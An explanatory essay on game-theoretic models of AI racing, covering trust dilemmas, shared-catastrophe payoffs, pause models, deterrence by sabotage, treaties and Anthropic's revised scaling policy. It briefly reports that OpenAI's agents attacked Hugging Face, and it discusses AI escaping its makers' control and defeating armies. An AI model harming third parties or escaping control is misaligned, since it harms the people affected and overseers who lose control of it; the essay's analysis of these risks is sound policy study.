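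Suppose a company could spend another month testing a new model. The tests would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would cost the company $20 billion, so the tests are worth $200 million. But the delay would also cut the company's chance of being first by ten percentage points. If being first is worth $1 billion, the delay costs $100 million and the company should run the tests. If the directors think being first is worth $100 billion, they will estimate the cost of the delay at $10 billion and probably skip the tests, even though the model is just as dangerous.

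When a company hurries like this, legislators and the people who repair software also have a month less to prepare. Rivals may see the hurry and conclude that the prize is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy this way. In 2025, they didn't think a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) had started, because governments were investing fairly little in the best models, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies gave their models away.

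They also explain how racing would hurt safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In a trust dilemma, each player would rather cooperate if the other cooperates, and defects only out of fear that the other will defect.

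The table shows what one of two identical states gets in each game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma figures to describe the view they reject. The trust dilemma figures come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). All the figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 10 |
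| This state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. In the trust dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If both hold back, neither has a reason to switch, but they can also get stuck racing each other.

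Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because winning it would be so dangerous. Like the racers, they start by assuming that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states know this.

If the first state to build powerful AI would dominate the others, a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres. Better security wouldn't solve this, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack. A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, and an AI that could defeat every army would be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one state such an advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the state did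 keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own courts, voters and soldiers.

This argument works best against people who expect a sudden and total victory. Someone who expects a useful but limited advantage can reject it, but also has less reason to race.

How much trust a state needs also depends on the payoffs. With the trust dilemma figures above, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

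In their example, a state races even though it fears extinction. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. A treaty that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, without anyone having to care more about humanity.

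### A race whose risk everyone shares

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. In his model, two players compete to deploy AGI first. If the AI turns out to be safe, the leader takes most or all of the prize. If it doesn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

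V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, and π is the chance that the AI is safe. D is what each player loses in a catastrophe, and I is what the leader spends on deployment.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, the leader takes all of it, deployment costs 8, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 200 |
|---|---|---|
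| Deploy first | −12 | −32 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −40 |
| Gain from going first | 8 | 8 |

The leader expects to lose 12 by deploying, but it would lose 20 by coming second, so it deploys. Doubling the harm from the catastrophe makes both choices worse by the same amount, because the follower suffers the catastrophe too, so going first is still better by 8.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes too small to justify the risk but large enough to make leading better than following. In this example, it runs from 10 to 35 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and from 10 to 60 when the loss is 200. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

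Good intentions can make the race worse. If a company thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%, it sees an extra benefit in going first, equal to a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would cause. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows as people become more afraid of a catastrophe. A company that is actually safer reduces the danger by going first, but both companies may believe they are the safer one.

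He suggests two ways to change the payoffs. Regulators could make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice what each player would lose in a catastrophe to remove the problem entirely. Nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. Developers could also agree in advance to share the prize. In the example where a catastrophe costs 100, the follower would have to get about 42% of the prize for the players to wait as long as someone who cared equally about both players would want.

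Tan also expects that a limited accident would do little to slow the race. Events in 2026 fit this only partly. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may not have thought that this release would decide the race. It may also have expected lawsuits and new laws that would hurt it more than its rivals.

### When stopping pays

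In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A state that pauses takes no such risk.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. W is the winner's advantage, and it runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. A state's expected payoff is:

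(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the state's own safety level and r is its rival's. A state's safety level is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses.

When two equally capable states compete and the winner gets everything, a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the expected value of racing alone is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. If a catastrophe is twice as bad (C = 2), it is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.30), or 0.45. If both states pause, they have equal chances of a safe win, so the expected value for each is 0.50.

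| What happens | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races alone | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Only its rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 1 and a trust dilemma when C is 2, with the change at about 1.59. Above that figure, a purely selfish state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, but until C reaches about 8.9, it still prefers to race if its rival races. Between those two figures, its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival to pause. To choose to pause, it has to be about 79% sure that its rival will too when C is 2, but only about 20% sure when C is 5.

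A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the change comes at about 0.81 instead of 1.59. More uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

Even when one state has a clear lead, the other may have reason to race. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard does best to race, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

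The word "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle is misleading in one respect. When both states pause in this model, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, which is why pausing is worth 0.50 to each. A real moratorium would leave both without superintelligence, and a state that valued that outcome at less than 0.50 would have to fear catastrophe more before it paused.

The 15% risk is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. In the model, the same number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains from it. If a state could gain the same speed with only a 5% risk, C would have to exceed about 6.8 before pausing became the better choice.

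Roussel and colleagues think that people's estimate of C is rising and that a stable moratorium may therefore be closer than most assume. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Their evidence about governments is weaker. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of their main examples, Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

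### Why the models disagree

The results differ mainly because the models differ in what a state achieves by waiting. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway, so waiting prevents nothing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states remove the whole 15% risk if both pause, but if only one pauses, the risk falls only to about 12%. This is why a state needs such a large C to pause while its rival races.

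Tan acknowledges that his game starts when the race is already under way, whereas a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon covers the choice that states make beforehand. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

His example changes if both players can choose not to deploy. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than the −12 from going first, so a player would wait if it trusted its rival to wait too. This would make the suicide region a trust dilemma. If the prize were worth 50 instead of 20, going first would yield 12, and a player would be tempted to deploy even if its rival waited, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. So the size of a shared catastrophe does matter to a selfish player if holding back might prevent it.

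We can't learn from the models whether China or the United States would hold back if the other did, or whether either could find out in time what the other was doing. The answers depend on the governments and inspectors involved, and could change from year to year.

### Is the prize as large as racers think?

The United States might also be wrong about what it would win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI may give its owner no decisive advantage over someone whose AI is slightly worse. A state might need to be fifteen steps ahead of its rivals rather than one, and they could stop it from getting there by copying its models, stealing them or sabotaging its data centres.

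An intelligence explosion might produce a lead that large, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the leading AI, in which case its developer would have won nothing. Solving that problem wouldn't make the winner safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways AI could cause a catastrophe even if it did what its owners wanted: people could misuse it, rivals could start a war to stop it, repeated disruption could make societies collapse, and people could gradually hand it so many decisions that they lost control.

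They therefore change two of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, lowering the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only just true, because racing alone is still worth as much as mutual restraint. Racing also still beats being the only one to hold back, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Restraint is clearly better only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. They give two reasons why it might be. Cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research, and extinction may be much worse than their payoffs reflect.

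Advocates of racing answer that restraint wouldn't stop the technology and would only give the lead to a worse actor. Aschenbrenner thinks that actor is the Chinese government, and that the survival of the free world depends on beating it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes rivals more likely to do so. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public statements nor known investments showed China pursuing a race to AGI. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

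That reply doesn't settle the hard case, in which a rival will probably race but might not. The evidence about China is also disputed. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba in arguing against a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's roadmap doesn't prove that a government is racing. But American companies make similar announcements, and many people in China presumably take them as evidence that the United States is racing.

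### Winning the race for democracy

The most direct response to a belief that the first developer wins is to try to be first. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first and keep its secrets from China. He also argues that a comfortable lead would make the technology safer, because the leader could use some of it to solve safety problems at the most dangerous moment.

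Amodei described a similar plan, called "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, limit its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits with countries that joined it, in the hope that its adversaries would eventually give up competing. He compared the result to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

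Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader could both avoid conflict and have time to stop for safety work. China might tolerate an American project if it thought that it could still win, but then the race would have to be close, and neither side could stop without risking losing it. If the Americans were far enough ahead to stop, China would have more reason to attack or sabotage the project. Katzke and Futerman also think that phrases such as "eternal 1991" give China good reason to be afraid.

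Chinese models have so far been about seven months behind on average, so the United States might be able to pause for a few months and stay ahead. But an American company usually leads its American rivals by only a few weeks, so it would lose its place if it stopped for three months alone. The plan therefore works only if the American government can make all the country's leading companies stop together, which is much of what advocates of regulation already want.

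### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to keep anyone from winning. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The proposal's appeal is that it doesn't require states to like or trust each other.

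Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat of attack by rivals might buy time but would probably not last. Chips and training methods keep improving, so developers will eventually no longer need the huge data centres that rivals can find and attack. Companies may also learn to protect their projects from hackers, perhaps with the help of AI. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at the wrong building because it had misread the activity inside.

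The threat also works only if every side believes in it. A government that doesn't consider superintelligence dangerous, or doesn't expect others to attack over it, may develop it anyway and start the war that the policy was meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because everyone knows what the weapons do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, since a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which is riskier.

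### Treaties and defences

Negotiated limits are the obvious answer to a trust dilemma, because each state wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that such agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise may also reveal secrets that would help an adversary defeat it. This problem is one reason the Baruch Plan failed.

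Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence. They draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one and when the technology isn't yet part of everyday life. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general meets neither condition, but a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

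That looks less certain now than it did in 2024. Companies use the same data centres to train commercial models and to automate their own research, and satellite images can't show which use a data centre is being put to. Inspectors would probably need to see records of how companies used their chips, and the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 doesn't include access to those records.

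Better inspections could also make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan expects a leader to slow down if it can see that its rival is years behind. But a laggard that sees the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system immediately rather than lose. He therefore wants states to combine inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

A society can also prepare for powerful AI whoever builds it, as Toner, and Bernardi and colleagues, recommend. People who doubt that any lead will be decisive have the most reason to rely on this approach, but it could also discourage a race. If a country can keep its power grid and nuclear deterrent working even against a rival with better AI, it loses less by coming second. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this lowers W, which makes it easier for both sides to pause. Such preparation would help much less against an AI that nobody controlled.

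Racing and resilience also hinder each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that faster AI doesn't make a parliament deliberate much faster, and that developers in a race have reasons to hide what the public would need to know.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026, partly because of what it expected its competitors to do. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

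The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are on the industry-wide list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blames a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

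Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the policy's section on industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic describes a different condition, under which its competitor-dependent commitments apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. The difference matters because a company can stop alone if it is far ahead, but in a close race it can stop only if its rivals do too.

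Anthropic had other reasons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers didn't. One reader in the discussion of that piece thought this impression was the natural one, since an earlier description of such commitments promised to delay development if needed and didn't mention what other companies were doing.

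Anthropic's reasoning is close to Tan's saviour premium, since it assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. It requires only that a company loses influence when it falls behind, not that the first developer wins everything. Anthropic also earns money by staying near the front, and outsiders can't tell how much that contributed to the change. The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakens promises, but weaker evidence about the effects of believing in a decisive prize.

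Anthropic gave up the stricter promise before any competitor had forced it to choose. It expected a situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while less careful developers moved ahead, but it writes that this "has not yet arisen". The July 2026 version has the same passage, so Anthropic evidently hadn't changed its mind by then.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. That summer it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But a company that pauses by choice can also resume when it likes, and it is most likely to resume early when a rival is catching up.

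A promise that depends on what competitors do suits a trust dilemma better than one that binds a single company, but only if the company making it can find out what its competitors are doing. Evaluators working inside each laboratory could provide that information, but by late September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had only promised to let them in.
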